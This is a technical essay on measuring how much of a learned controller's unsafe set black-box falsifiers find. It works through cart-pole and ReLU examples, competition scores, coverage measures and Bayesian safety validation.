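# Measuring How Much of a Learned Controller's Known Unsafe Set a Black-Box Search Finds

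## What a falsifier is and what its recall would measure

A falsifier is a program that runs simulations of a controlled system, searching for one that breaks a safety requirement. Engineers use falsifiers on automatic transmissions, pacemakers and aircraft collision avoidance systems, and more recently on learned controllers, which are control policies, usually neural networks, produced by training. The falsifier treats the system as a black box, so it sets the inputs and checks the outcome of each simulation without needing access to the controller's code or weights.

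*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks for this kind of testing: finding disturbances that make the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. None of these tasks requires finding every failure. Recall, a term from information retrieval, is the share of all failures that a search finds. Computing it requires a complete set of failures to compare against. Nobody has one for most systems, but for small systems one can compute the full set or come close.

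### A pole on a cart

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a standard toy problem, a cart that slides along a track with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At every time step, a neural network reads the state and outputs a horizontal force meant to keep the pole up. A second force, the disturbance, also pushes the cart. The simulator computes the next state from both forces, and the network then reads that state, so the controller and cart form a closed loop.

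Testing the network alone is not enough because the network runs in a loop. A slightly wrong push changes what the network sees next, so errors can build up over steps that each look harmless. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) similarly note in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that tools that certify a network's output for a given input do not show whether the closed loop is safe.

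The safety requirement is that the cart stays within a maximum distance of its starting point and the pole within a maximum angle. A run fails when either limit is exceeded. Koren and colleagues start every run at rest with the pole upright, so runs differ only in their sequence of disturbance forces. The unsafe set is then the set of all disturbance sequences that end in failure. If the disturbances are switched off and the starting state varies instead, the unsafe set is a region in a four-dimensional space. This choice matters for what follows because a disturbance sequence for a 100-step run has 100 values, compared with four for a starting state.

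### Choosing the next simulation

As long as every run passes, a search can't use pass-or-fail verdicts to tell which runs came closer to a violation. Most falsifiers therefore compute robustness, a number for how far a run stayed from violating the requirement. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must not exceed 60 km/h within 30 seconds. Robustness is the smallest value of 60 minus the speed over that time. A run that peaks at 55 gets 5, and a run that peaks at 62 gets −2, which is a violation. For the cart and pole, robustness would be the smallest value either margin reaches during the run. Mixing metres and radians is a problem because the signal with the larger numbers can mask the other one, and at least one current tool, ForeSee, exists mainly to avoid this.

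Random search does not use robustness to choose inputs. It draws each input independently from the allowed range. If sampling is uniform, the chance that a draw lands in a failure region depends only on how much of the search space the region fills.

Guided search tries to push robustness below zero. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes one set-up of Breach, a MATLAB toolbox. Breach first tests up to 64 "corner" inputs, where every value is at an extreme of its range, then adds quasi-random samples to bring the total to 100. It then runs Nelder-Mead, a downhill search that needs no gradients, starting from the inputs with the lowest robustness. Among newer tools, ARIsTEO fits a cheap substitute model and searches that, while GLLMPro gives a large language model the list of past inputs and their robustness and asks it for new ones. But all these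 tools look for low robustness, so they have nothing to guide them towards a small failure region when the inputs around it have robustness well above zero.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) asks for something more specific, the most likely disturbance sequence that causes a failure. It sets the search up as a Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning, but with the roles reversed: the controller is fixed, and the learner chooses the disturbances. If p(a) is the likelihood of disturbance a, and the disturbances are independent, the aim is to maximise the product of all the p(a) in a run, subject to the run ending in failure. Julian and colleagues write the reward as follows:

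- 0 on reaching a failure;
- log p(a) at each ordinary step;
- −α − β × (distance from failure) if the run ends without one.

The constants α and β are very large (10,000 and 1,000 for the cart and pole), so in practice a failing run scores higher than one that only came close to failing. Among failing runs, the logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure has the highest total.

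Monte Carlo tree search can search for that total by growing a tree of disturbance sequences. At each state s it counts its visits, N(s), and the times it has tried each disturbance a, N(s,a), and it estimates the reward that follows, Q(s,a). If it has tried few disturbances relative to the number of visits, it adds a new one. Otherwise it takes the disturbance with the largest value of Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s,a)). The first term favours disturbances that have led to high reward, the second favours those rarely tried, and c sets the weight of the second. The search gets its first estimate for a new branch by continuing the run at random, then uses the result to update the estimates for every branch above it.

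Julian and colleagues applied AST to a small network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway from camera images, with changes to the pixels as the disturbance. One failing sequence took 26 steps with pixel changes of 0.028 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and had a log-likelihood of −125.8. Another took 11 steps with changes of 0.040 and had a log-likelihood of −98.1. AST ranks the shorter sequence higher because it is more likely overall, even though each of its steps is less likely.

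Koren and colleagues concede that AST is "susceptible to local convergence", meaning that it can settle on a failure that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Perfect convergence would not help recall either, because if a search always reached the single most likely failure, its objective would not reward visiting a second one. In practice AST passes through many failing sequences on the way, and Koren and colleagues mention that it found a variety of failures in the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. Measuring recall would show how much of the unsafe set those failures cover.

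### What the usual scores record

The standing public comparison of falsifiers is the yearly competition of the ARCH workshop (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems). *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. Under the rules, each tool runs ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. That cap dates from 2023, according to *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023); in 2021 it was 300. The results tables give the number of trials that found a violation, how many of those an independent check confirmed, and the mean and median number of simulations in the successful trials only. A tool typically stops at its first violation, so a trial contributes at most one failure.

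In one benchmark, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a set height. With a fixed input format, uniform random sampling found a violation of the requirement in all ten trials, after 277 simulations on average. A version of Bayesian optimisation also succeeded in all ten, after an average of 76. This is the right comparison if simulations take a lot of computation and one wants a single counterexample.

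Papers that introduce a new tool tend to report its successes, time and simulations. Xie and colleagues did this for their falsifier, Mosaic, on nine learned controllers, with 30 trials per problem. The reported averages are mostly between about 50 and 110 simulations, so they must exclude the 20,000 random runs Mosaic first uses to build a simplified model of the closed loop. On one controller for a chemical reactor, random sampling and a variant of Mosaic both succeeded in 30 of 30 trials, while Breach succeeded in 18. These scores don't show whether random sampling and the Mosaic variant found the same failures.

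A falsifier's success count and average number of simulations can hide the fact that it missed an entire failure region. Suppose a controller's failures form two separate regions, A with 4% of the search space and B with 0.04%. Random search, which draws inputs until it hits either region, needs about 25 simulations on average and succeeds in practically every trial that allows a few hundred. About 99% of the failures it finds are in A, and the chance that thirty trials all end in A is about 74%. Without B, the success count would still be 30 of 30, and the expected number of simulations would rise only from 24.75 to 25, too small a change to reveal that B exists.

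A guided search can do even worse than this. If region A contains one of the corner inputs that Breach tests first, and Breach tests the corners in the same order each time, then all 30 trials return the same input. Another tool that split its finds evenly between A and B would also score 30 of 30. The failure rate, which is the share of a falsifier's simulations that fail, has the same defect, because a search that never leaves region A can reach 100%.

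The inverse of the average number of simulations random search needs to find a failure estimates the share of the input space that fails. Random search needed an average of 23.8 simulations on the reactor controller, which suggests that roughly 4% of the inputs fail. This estimate doesn't show how many failing regions there are or where they lie. Guided search doesn't provide even this estimate, because it samples unevenly by design.

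One algorithm in the 2026 competition, Part-X, did report on the size of the unsafe set. It divides the search space into pieces and puts 95% confidence bounds on the share that fails. Two requirements on a hand-designed gearbox controller were both falsified in ten trials out of ten, yet Part-X puts the failing share between 84% and 100% for one and sets both bounds at 0 for the other. So a search can get a perfect score whether nearly all of the space fails or almost none of it does. The zero is hard to believe, though, because uniform random sampling found a violation of the second requirement in all ten trials, after 74 simulations on average, which suggests a failing share of a little over 1%. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these bounds in depth, and I would not use them to score anything yet.

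A score of zero is just as ambiguous. In another 2026 benchmark, a recurrent neural network controls a steam condenser, and no tool that attempted it found a violation. Yet Ernst and colleagues report that in 2021 Breach, using pulse-shaped inputs, found a violation of the same requirement formula in 48 of 50 trials. One version of the 2026 benchmark allows any piecewise continuous input, which includes pulses, so it seems that violations exist and every 2026 search missed them.

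Coverage, a popular score in neural network testing, does not fill the gap either. It measures how much of a network's internal states, inputs and outputs a set of tests exercises. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the method. It describes the link between higher coverage and finding more errors as an underlying assumption, and lists the correlation between structural coverage and testing goals as an open challenge.

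### What to compare against

Comparing the unsafe cases a falsifier finds with the full unsafe set would measure its recall, but that set is hard to compute when the input has many dimensions. In one competition benchmark, a chain of five cars, the input consists of 20 throttle values and 20 brake values. Trying every combination of ten settings for each of the 40 values would take 10⁴⁰ simulations. Formal methods avoid running every case, but they also have limits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) ranks methods that check a discrete model of the environment as the most formal and the least scalable. It places reachability analysis, which computes the states a system can reach, somewhere in the middle. Julian and colleagues restrict verification of closed-loop neural controllers to networks with few inputs and environments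 with an adequate model.

A grid needs far fewer simulations when there are few dimensions. The magnet benchmark's fixed input format has three constant segments, each set by one number, so a grid of 100 values per number takes a million simulations. The cart and pole has four starting numbers, so the same grid would take 100 million short simulations, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

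A comparison on a system like that can show which regions a particular falsifier missed on a particular controller with a fixed budget. It can also distinguish two tools with the same success rate, and show whether the missed regions are small, remote or have no slope leading to them. It cannot measure recall in the 40-dimensional case. Poor recall probably carries over to that case better than good recall does, because a search that overlooks a region in three dimensions has no obvious reason to do better in forty, while a search that finds every region in three may simply have had enough simulations to fill the space.

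How far a comparison can be trusted depends on its reference set, the computed stand-in for the unsafe set. An exact reference set classifies every input correctly. This is possible when the designer of a test system deliberately built in the failure regions, or when the system has finitely many states and a program can check them all. The set is exact only for the model, which may differ from the machine.

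Bounding an unsafe set from both sides gives an inner region, where every point provably fails, and an outer region, which contains every failure. If a falsifier finds nothing in some part of the inner region, it has certainly missed failures there. Between the two boundaries, a point it doesn't report may be a missed failure or a safe point, so recall can only be given as a range, and a wide gap between the boundaries makes that range useless.

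A sampled approximation comes from running many simulations, on a grid or at random, and using the failures as the reference set. It can miss a region that lies between grid points or that random draws seldom reach, so it has the same weakness as the falsifier, even with a larger simulation budget. Before they applied AST to the taxiing Cessna, Julian and colleagues ran 400 random simulations with undisturbed images. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centre line, and the failure limit was ten metres. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs without a failure), the failure probability under the same conditions could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. A reference set built from those runs would have been empty, and recall against it would have been undefined.

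## How recall is defined and computed

A falsifier returns a finite list of failing points. When a system's states are continuous, its unsafe set usually consists of whole regions. A finite list of points has no length, area or volume, so it covers 0% of those regions. A useful score therefore needs a rule for how much of the surrounding region to count as found for each point, and the choice of rule can change the score as much as the choice of falsifier.

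### A system with a known unsafe set

The state is a single number x. Runs start anywhere between 0 and 0.95, and a run fails as soon as x exceeds 1. At each step the new state is x' = x + u, where the controller sets

u = −0.1x + 92[relu(x − 0.59) − 2 relu(x − 0.60) + relu(x − 0.61)]

and relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Many neural networks use this function, and the controller has the form of a very small one, with a single layer of four ReLU units. But its weights are hand-picked, not trained, so it is no evidence of how often trained controllers have faults like this one.

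The square bracket is zero below 0.59 and above 0.61, with a peak of 0.01 at x = 0.60. Almost everywhere, then, the controller shrinks x by 10% per step. Between 0.59 and 0.61 it pushes x upwards instead, and a start at 0.60 jumps to 1.46. The closed loop has these pieces:

- x' = 0.9x, for x below 0.59 or above 0.61;
- x' = 92.9x − 54.28, for x from 0.59 to 0.60;
- x' = −91.1x + 56.12, for x from 0.60 to 0.61.

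Setting x' = 1 in the second and third formulas gives x = 0.59505 and x = 0.60505. Every start between these values fails at the first step. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) does this calculation for ReLU networks in general. On each piece, the network follows a linear formula x' = Cx + d, so the states in that piece that land in a target {y : Ay ≤ b} are those with ACx ≤ b − Ad. For T steps, the method joins T copies of the network end to end and treats them as one network.

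A starting value above 0.61 shrinks by 10% per step and fails if it lands in the strip. Dividing the strip's ends by 0.9 gives the starting values that land in it after one step, and each further division gives those that take one more step. A fifth division would give a strip that begins at 1.008, outside the range.

| Fails at step | Strip of failing starts | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59505 to 0.60505 | 0.0100 |
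| 2 | 0.66117 to 0.67228 | 0.0111 |
| 3 | 0.73463 to 0.74697 | 0.0123 |
| 4 | 0.81625 to 0.82997 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.90695 to 0.92219 | 0.0152 |

The four copies are centred near 0.667, 0.741, 0.823 and 0.915. The five strips have a total length of 0.0624, or 6.6% of the starting range.

The unsafe set also includes starts outside these five strips. Just beside the main strip, the controller's push is too weak to cause a failure at once but still raises x sharply. It spreads the starts from 0.59 to 0.59505 over the range from 0.531 to 1, which includes all five strips. This short interval therefore contains five slivers of failing starts, each 1/92.9 as wide as the corresponding strip. The interval on the other side of the main strip contains five more, each 1/91.1 as wide as the corresponding strip. These ten slivers are between 0.0001 and 0.0002 wide, and each has four slightly wider copies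 further right, just as the main strip does.

The slivers produce thinner slivers in the same way, without end. Each generation's total length is 13.6% of the previous one's, so the full unsafe set has length 0.0624 + 0.0085 + 0.0011 + … = 0.0722, or 7.6% of the starting range. Slivers account for 0.0098 of this length.

The start x = 0.66 is in one of them. It lies just below the second strip, and its run goes

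0.66 → 0.594 → 0.9026 → 0.8123 → 0.7311 → 0.6580 → 0.5922 → 0.7350 → 0.6615 → 0.5953 → 1.0277.

The controller pushes the state upwards from 0.594, again from 0.5922, and a third time from 0.5953. Only the third push takes the state past 1, and the failure occurs at step 10. This narrow interval is about 0.0000024 wide. A run that starts at 0.6599999 peaks at 0.989 and then shrinks without growing again.

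### What a failing point earns

Suppose a search tests starts at 0, 0.02, 0.04, up to 0.94, which takes 48 simulations. Five of them fail: 0.60, 0.66, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92. The search misses the strip near 0.667, one of the five strips, because no grid point falls in it. The failure at 0.66 is in a separate, tiny sliver, so five failures don't mean that the search found all five strips.

Recall by volume measures how much of the unsafe set's volume the search has found. In one dimension, volume is length. The calculations that follow use the five strips, without the slivers, as the reference set.

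The simplest rule divides the search space into cells and counts the whole unsafe part of a cell as found if the search found a failure there. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) also counts cells, but to measure exploration. Its measure, cell occupancy, is the logarithm of the number of cells that contain a test divided by the logarithm of the total number of cells. Cell occupancy does not measure recall because it includes tests that passed as well as tests that failed.

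A second rule credits the search with everything unsafe within a fixed distance of a failing point. The literature gives some support to the idea that failures fill a ball. Adimoolam and colleagues define an ε-robust counterexample as one with a neighbourhood of failures that contains a ball of radius ε. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), which studies an aircraft collision avoidance system, describes a system as robustly unsafe if a whole ball of starting states leads to failure through the same sequence of commands. The size of the ball depends on the system in both definitions, but the evaluator picks the radius in a recall score, so the true ball may be far smaller, as it is around 0.66.

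The third rule fits a model to the simulations and counts an unsafe point as found if the model predicts that it will fail. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021), the source of the algorithm that bounded failing shares in the 2026 competition, fits a Gaussian process to each piece of the search space. This model predicts a robustness and an uncertainty at every point. Part-X classes a piece as safe if a pessimistic estimate of its lowest robustness is above zero, and as failing if the estimate of its highest robustness is below zero with the same confidence. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the piece. Pedrielli and colleagues divide the failing volume by the volume of the search space and call the result the falsification volume. It estimates the size of the unsafe set, which is the denominator of recall, not recall itself.

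Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) also use a Gaussian process in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, but they fit it to pass-or-fail results and predict failure wherever the model's value is at least 0.5.

The simplest model for the 48-run grid connects the robustness values of neighbouring tests with straight lines, where robustness is 1 minus the highest x in the run. It predicts failures wherever the line is below zero. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same 48 simulations.

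| Rule | Recall by volume |
|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.001 | 13% |
| Ball of radius 0.005 | 64% |
| Ball of radius 0.01 | 91% |
| Cells 0.01 wide, edges at 0, 0.01, 0.02, … | 53% |
| The same cells shifted by half a cell | 64% |
| Straight lines between tests | 80% |
| The whole strip for any hit inside it | 82% |

The 91% overstates what the search found, because with a radius of 0.01 the ball around 0.66 covers 80% of the strip near 0.667, where the search never ran a simulation. A radius of 0.001 makes recall too low. Five failures can then cover at most 16% of the strips, and even a search that knew where the strips were would need more than 30 failures to cover them all. Recall by volume is therefore comparable only between falsifiers scored with the same rule and radius, and an evaluator who picks the radius after seeing the results can favour whichever falsifier they like.

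Under the model rule, recall should come with precision, the share of the predicted region that really fails, because a model that predicts failure everywhere has a recall of 100%. A model that draws straight lines between tests has a precision of 51%, so about half of what it marks as failing is safe. Surrogate accuracy, the share of the space where model and system agree, can't replace recall or precision, because a model that predicts no failures agrees with this system on 92.4% of starts.

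When the reference set is a list of points, some scores use distances between points instead of volume. Examples include coverage inverted distance and nearest-neighbour density and coverage.

### Recall by volume, probability, count and region

Let U be the reference set and C the part of it that the chosen rule credits to the search. Then:

- recall by volume is the volume of C divided by the volume of U;
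- recall by probability is the probability that a run starts in C divided by the probability that it starts in U;
- recall by count is the number of failing cases found divided by the number of failing cases that exist;
- recall by region is the number of separate regions with at least one failure found divided by the number of regions.

If the search is over disturbance sequences or scenario parameters, these take the place of starting states.

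Recall by volume and recall by probability are equal when all starts are equally likely. They can differ if the likelihood of a start falls linearly from its highest value at 0 to zero at 0.95. The strip near 0.915 then has 24% of the five strips' volume but only 5% of their probability, while the main strip near 0.60 has 16% of the volume and 30% of the probability. A search that misses the main strip misses the most likely failures, which recall by volume does not reflect.

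Computing the probabilities is easy in low dimensions. To estimate the failure probability in two-dimensional problems, Moss and colleagues weight each point on a 500 × 500 grid by its likelihood, then divide the weight of the points predicted to fail by the total weight. For recall, one would divide the weight of the credited points by the weight of the points in U. The weakness of this method is that someone has to supply the likelihoods. For a neural network that detects runways, Moss and colleagues use a normal distribution of glide slopes with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. They say that flight data could give a more accurate distribution.

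Recall by **count** requires a finite number of cases. If starts in the example are multiples of 0.001, there are 951 of them and 73 fail, 62 in the strips and 11 in slivers. The 48-run grid finds five of the 73, a recall of 6.8%. This measure needs no rule about cells or balls, but the budget limits the score. Even if all 48 runs failed, each at a different start, recall would be only 66%. A low recall by count may therefore just reflect a small budget, so the fair comparison is with the best score the budget allows.

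Software testing has long called recall by count the fault detection ratio, which is the number of faults a set of tests detects divided by the number present. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 140 papers on test methods that spread random inputs evenly. About 15% of the papers with experiments used this ratio, while 73% used the expected number of tests until the first failure.

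One fault can cause many failing inputs. Here, the spike at 0.60 causes all five strips and every sliver. Finding a single failure anywhere would bring the fault detection ratio to 100%, and a developer who traced that failure back to the spike could remove the whole unsafe set at once. Finding 20% of the regions may therefore be enough to fix all of them, which is a fair objection to recall in general. The objection is weaker for a trained network, because it has no line of code to correct and retraining on failures from one region gives no assurance about the others.

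Recall by **region** matters most for spotting blind spots and is the hardest to define. The example has infinitely many slivers, so if each one counts as a region, every search has a recall by region of zero. A minimum width of 0.001 leaves only the five strips, but it removes 13.6% of the unsafe volume, including 0.66, which is a real failure even if it is hard to hit. Any score by region should state its cut-off and how much of the unsafe set lies below it.

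### Scoring three searches

Random search is the easiest to score because a formula gives the probability that it misses a region. If the region fills a share p of the search space, one uniform draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.

A single draw lands in one of the five strips with probability p = 0.0657, so 100 draws find at least one failure about 99.9% of the time, or 99.96% if the slivers are counted. For the narrowest strip alone, p is 0.0105, and 100 draws miss it 35% of the time. They miss the widest strip 20% of the time. On average, 100 draws hit 3.6 of the five strips, and they hit all five only about 20% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure takes 38 draws, but a 95% chance of hitting all five strips takes about 365.

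Corso and colleagues give a general inequality that bounds the probability of finding no failures in N runs. The bound is 2e^(−2Np²), which is much looser than the exact value, (1 − p)^N, when failures are rare. At the example's full failing share of 7.6%, the bound for 100 runs is 63%, while the exact probability is 0.04%.

A grid has no such randomness, but its score depends on where it starts. The grid from 0 has points in four strips. Shifted by 0.01 to run from 0.01 to 0.95, it has points in only two, near 0.667 and 0.915. Its test at 0.83 misses the strip near 0.823 by 0.00003, peaking at 0.998 and passing. With the spacing halved to 0.01, the grid hits all five strips wherever it starts, because even the narrowest strip is very slightly wider than 0.01. This takes 95 or 96 runs, while 100 random draws hit all five strips one time in five.

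The third search moves towards lower robustness. On 87% of the starting range the run only ever shrinks, so robustness is 1 − x and falls steadily towards the end point x = 0.95, which is safe by a margin of 0.05. If the search first tests both ends of the range, as Breach was set up to do in the 2021 competition, and continues from the one with lower robustness, it begins at 0.95. Every start less than 0.027 to the left of that point has higher robustness, leaving aside the slivers and their edges. With steps smaller than 0.027, the search therefore stays at 0.95 and finds nothing. Breach also takes quasi-random samples, which would almost certainly hit a strip.

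Robustness is still of some use on this system. From most other starting points, a downhill search with small steps reaches the next strip to its right. It then stays there, so finding the other four requires starting points spread over the whole range.

The table shows scores for these searches and for a guided search that finds the strip near 0.915 and then stays in it. Any hit counts as finding the whole strip, and the probabilities use the falling likelihood described above.

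| Search | Failure rate | Strips found | Recall by volume | Recall by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 uniform draws, on average | 7.6% | 3.6 of 5 | 74% | 70% |
| Grid from 0, 48 runs | 10.4% | 4 of 5 | 82% | 73% |
| Grid from 0.01, 48 runs | 4.2% | 2 of 5 | 42% | 32% |
| Downhill from 0.95, small steps | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Guided search that stays near 0.915 | near 100% | 1 of 5 | 24% | 5% |

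The search with by far the highest failure rate has the second-lowest recall. More failures need not mean more distinct ones, and Huang and colleagues report the same criticism of the expected number of failures, a score that only one paper in their review used. They use the term "failure rate" differently, for the share of all possible inputs that fail.

This happens with learned controllers too. *FATE-VLA* (2026) tests four vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and reports the failure rate separately from the variety of the failing trajectories. Its new methods beat both baselines on failure rate by a wide margin for three of the four models. But one method, guided by a decision tree, sometimes found less varied failures than a baseline because it kept returning to a single cluster. The variety score is not recall,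 since nobody knows the full unsafe set of these models, but it does reveal this clustering, which the failure rate does not.

### Scores that need no reference set

Without a reference set, evaluators often measure how well the tests fill the search space, usually by dispersion. Corso and colleagues define dispersion as the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. *Paracosm* (2019), a tool for testing self-driving cars, uses the volume of the largest empty ball or box instead. Low dispersion means the tests leave no large gaps.

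The two 48-run grids are mirror images of each other, so they have the same dispersion, 0.01, or 0.02 by the volume definition. Star discrepancy, which is the largest difference between the share of tests in some part of the space and that part's share of the volume, is 0.02 for both, close to the ideal value of zero. With cells 0.01 wide, cell occupancy is 0.85 for both, even though half the cells are empty. Yet one grid finds twice as many strips as the other. Dispersion depends only on where the tests fell, so it would be the same if none of them had failed.

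If the dispersion is less than half the width of a region, that region must contain a test, which is why a spacing of 0.01 finds every strip in the example. Adimoolam and colleagues prove more generally that a search that keeps entering new cells will find a failure if the system responds continuously, an ε-robust counterexample exists, and the cells are small enough. The required cell size depends on the failure being sought. A grid would need nearly 400,000 runs to be certain of hitting the sliver around 0.66.

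The largest gap is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly pessimistic, so Corso and colleagues also describe a measure based on average distance. It uses a grid of n checkpoints with spacing δ. The distance d from each checkpoint to the nearest test is capped at δ, and the score is 1 minus the average of d/δ, so it equals 1 when there is a test at every checkpoint.

In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) apply this average to failures only, which brings it closer to recall. One of their systems has a learned controller, a two-layer network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pendulum. The disturbance is a small random torque at each of 50 time steps, and a run fails when the pendulum tips past 0.5 radians. They draw 10,000 samples with each of three methods and report both the failure rate and the coverage of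 the failures. Across all their experiments, their gradient-based sampler covers more of the space than the black-box methods.

A higher score here means failures in more places, but the maximum score is unknown without the unsafe set. In the ReLU example, with checkpoints 0.01 apart, the five failures from the first grid score 0.05. A search that returned every point of all five strips would score only about 0.12, because most checkpoints are far from any failure. The grid's 0.05 is therefore over 40% of the maximum. On the pendulum, the score can rank samplers, but it can't show how much of the unsafe set the best one found.

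Another option is to measure distances between the failures themselves. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use tests that need few resources, such as simulations, to choose a limited number of resource-intensive ones. They count the failures found and score their diversity using pairwise distances. Their tasks include a learned policy for a robot arm and a driving planner whose scenarios have 384 dimensions, far too many for a reference set. They report finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and active-learning methods, and the highest diversity on every task.

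Pairwise distance, at least when it is a plain average over all pairs, can be higher for a search that finds fewer regions. In the ReLU example, a search that finds one failure at the centre of each strip has an average distance of 0.157. A search that finds only the first and last strips has an average of 0.315, twice as high, although it finds only two of the five regions.

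## Systems built with known failure regions

The unsafe set is easiest to know when a designer defines it first and builds the system around it. Structural engineers have long tested reliability software this way. UQTestFuns' *Test Functions for Reliability Analysis* lists formulas for beams, cracked pipes and abstract shapes, some from the early 1990s and many with only two inputs. A point fails when the formula's value crosses a threshold, so evaluating the formula is enough to classify any point correctly.

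Moss and colleagues tested their search method, Bayesian safety validation, on three problems of this type. Each consists of a rule that labels points in a square as passing or failing, and a likelihood for every point. None has a controller or runs over time.

### Three problems with known answers

In the first problem, both inputs range from −10 to 5, and a point fails if (x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)² ≤ 200. The failure region is a single ellipse, cut off by the edges of the input square, and fills about a third of the square. The likely inputs are far from the ellipse, so the failure probability under the stated distributions is only about 4 in 100 million. Almost all of that probability lies along one edge of the region, so a search could find most of the region's volume and still have a recall by probability near zero.

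In the second problem, the failure regions are two separate squares in a 10 × 10 domain, one less likely than the other. In the third, both inputs range from −6 to 6, and a point fails if (x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)² ≤ 15. The left side of this inequality has four minima, but two of them fall in the same failure region at this threshold, so there are three regions, all with curved edges. In both problems, roughly 5% of the domain fails, based on the share of evenly spread tests that failed.

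### A model that chooses the next test

Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process to the pass-or-fail results so far and uses it to pick new tests. This relies on the assumption that nearby inputs give similar results. Here the correlation between two inputs at distance d is exp(−d/0.905), so it is 33% at a distance of one unit and below 1% at five.

A Gaussian process can predict any number, but test results are only 0 (pass) or 1 (fail). The algorithm therefore moves the two values slightly inwards, to ε and 1 − ε, and converts them to log-odds, which can take any value. It fits the process to the log-odds and converts the predictions back into failure probabilities. Far from any test, the predicted log-odds return to zero, a failure probability of 0.5. In a gap between passing tests, the prediction rises towards 0.5 but normally stays below it, so the model classes the gap as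 safe even if it contains a small failure region. The only warning is the model's higher uncertainty there.

Each round adds three tests. Let f̂(x) be the predicted failure probability at x, σ̂(x) its uncertainty, p(x) the likelihood of x in operation, t the round number and α a constant. The three rules are:

- exploration tests the point with the largest σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/αt);
- boundary refinement tests the point with the largest [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt);
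- failure sampling draws a random point from the region where f̂(x) + 0.1σ̂(x) is at least 0.5, favouring points that are likely in operation and that the model expects to fail.

In the second rule, f̂(1 − f̂) is largest where the model gives even odds of failure, which is the predicted edge of a failure region. The exponent 1/αt reduces the effect of likelihood with each round. With α = 1, a point that is a thousand times less likely than another gets a thousandth of the other point's weight in round 1 but half of it by round 10.

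### How well it did

Moss and colleagues first compared Bayesian safety validation with plain random sampling and with population Monte Carlo, which adapts its sampling distribution as results come in. Both baselines had 252,500 samples per run. The Bayesian method's estimate of the failure probability settled within 1,000 samples on every problem, and after closer to 100 on the first two. Random sampling gave no estimate for the problem with a single large failure region, where the failure probability is 4 in 100 million and 252,500 samples would contain 0.01 failures on average.

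In a second comparison, every method used 999 tests and the same Gaussian process was fitted to the results, so the methods differed only in where they put their tests. The baselines were uniform random draws, a grid, and two schemes that spread points more evenly than chance (Latin hypercube and Sobol). Each cell in the table gives the relative error in the failure probability, then the agreement, which is the share of the domain that the fitted model classifies correctly.

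| Choice of tests | One region | Two squares | Three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 44.8%, 99.22% | 24.5%, 99.07% | 10.5%, 98.64% |
| Sobol sequence | 51.2%, 99.12% | 27.1%, 99.35% | 0.8%, 98.81% |
| Grid | 58.2%, 99.33% | 26.5%, 98.94% | 0.3%, 99.00% |
| Uniform random | 26.0%, 99.19% | 17.0%, 99.09% | 4.9%, 98.71% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 0.7%, 99.98% | 0.7%, 100% | 0.1%, 99.84% |

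Bayesian safety validation had the lowest error and the highest agreement on all three problems, although the grid and the Sobol sequence came close to its error on the third. The comparison may not test discovery, however, because the smallest of the three curved regions fills about 0.7% of the domain, and 999 uniform draws would miss a region that size about once in a thousand runs. With this budget, every method would almost certainly find every curved region, so the scores mostly measure how accurately each method outlined the regions.

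### Why agreement is not recall

Agreement is another name for surrogate accuracy, and it has the flaw shown in the ReLU example. If 1% of a domain is unsafe, a model that never predicts a failure still scores 99%. All the agreement scores in the table are near or above 99%, so they need converting before they mean much.

If the model agrees with the truth on a share A of the domain, it is wrong on 1 − A. At worst, all of its errors are missed failures. If a share s of the domain is unsafe, then

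recall by volume ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/s.

If s is 1%, recall could be zero at 99% agreement, but it must be at least 90% at 99.9% agreement. The missing part, up to 10% of the unsafe set, could still be a whole separate region.

A given accuracy guarantees a higher recall on the test problems because more of their domain fails. On the three curved regions, where s is about 5%, uniform sampling's accuracy of 98.71% guarantees a recall of about 74%, and Bayesian safety validation's 99.84% guarantees about 97%. Each region holds more than a tenth of the unsafe volume, so Bayesian safety validation cannot have missed any of them entirely. The true recall may be higher than these minimums, since some of the errors may be false alarms.

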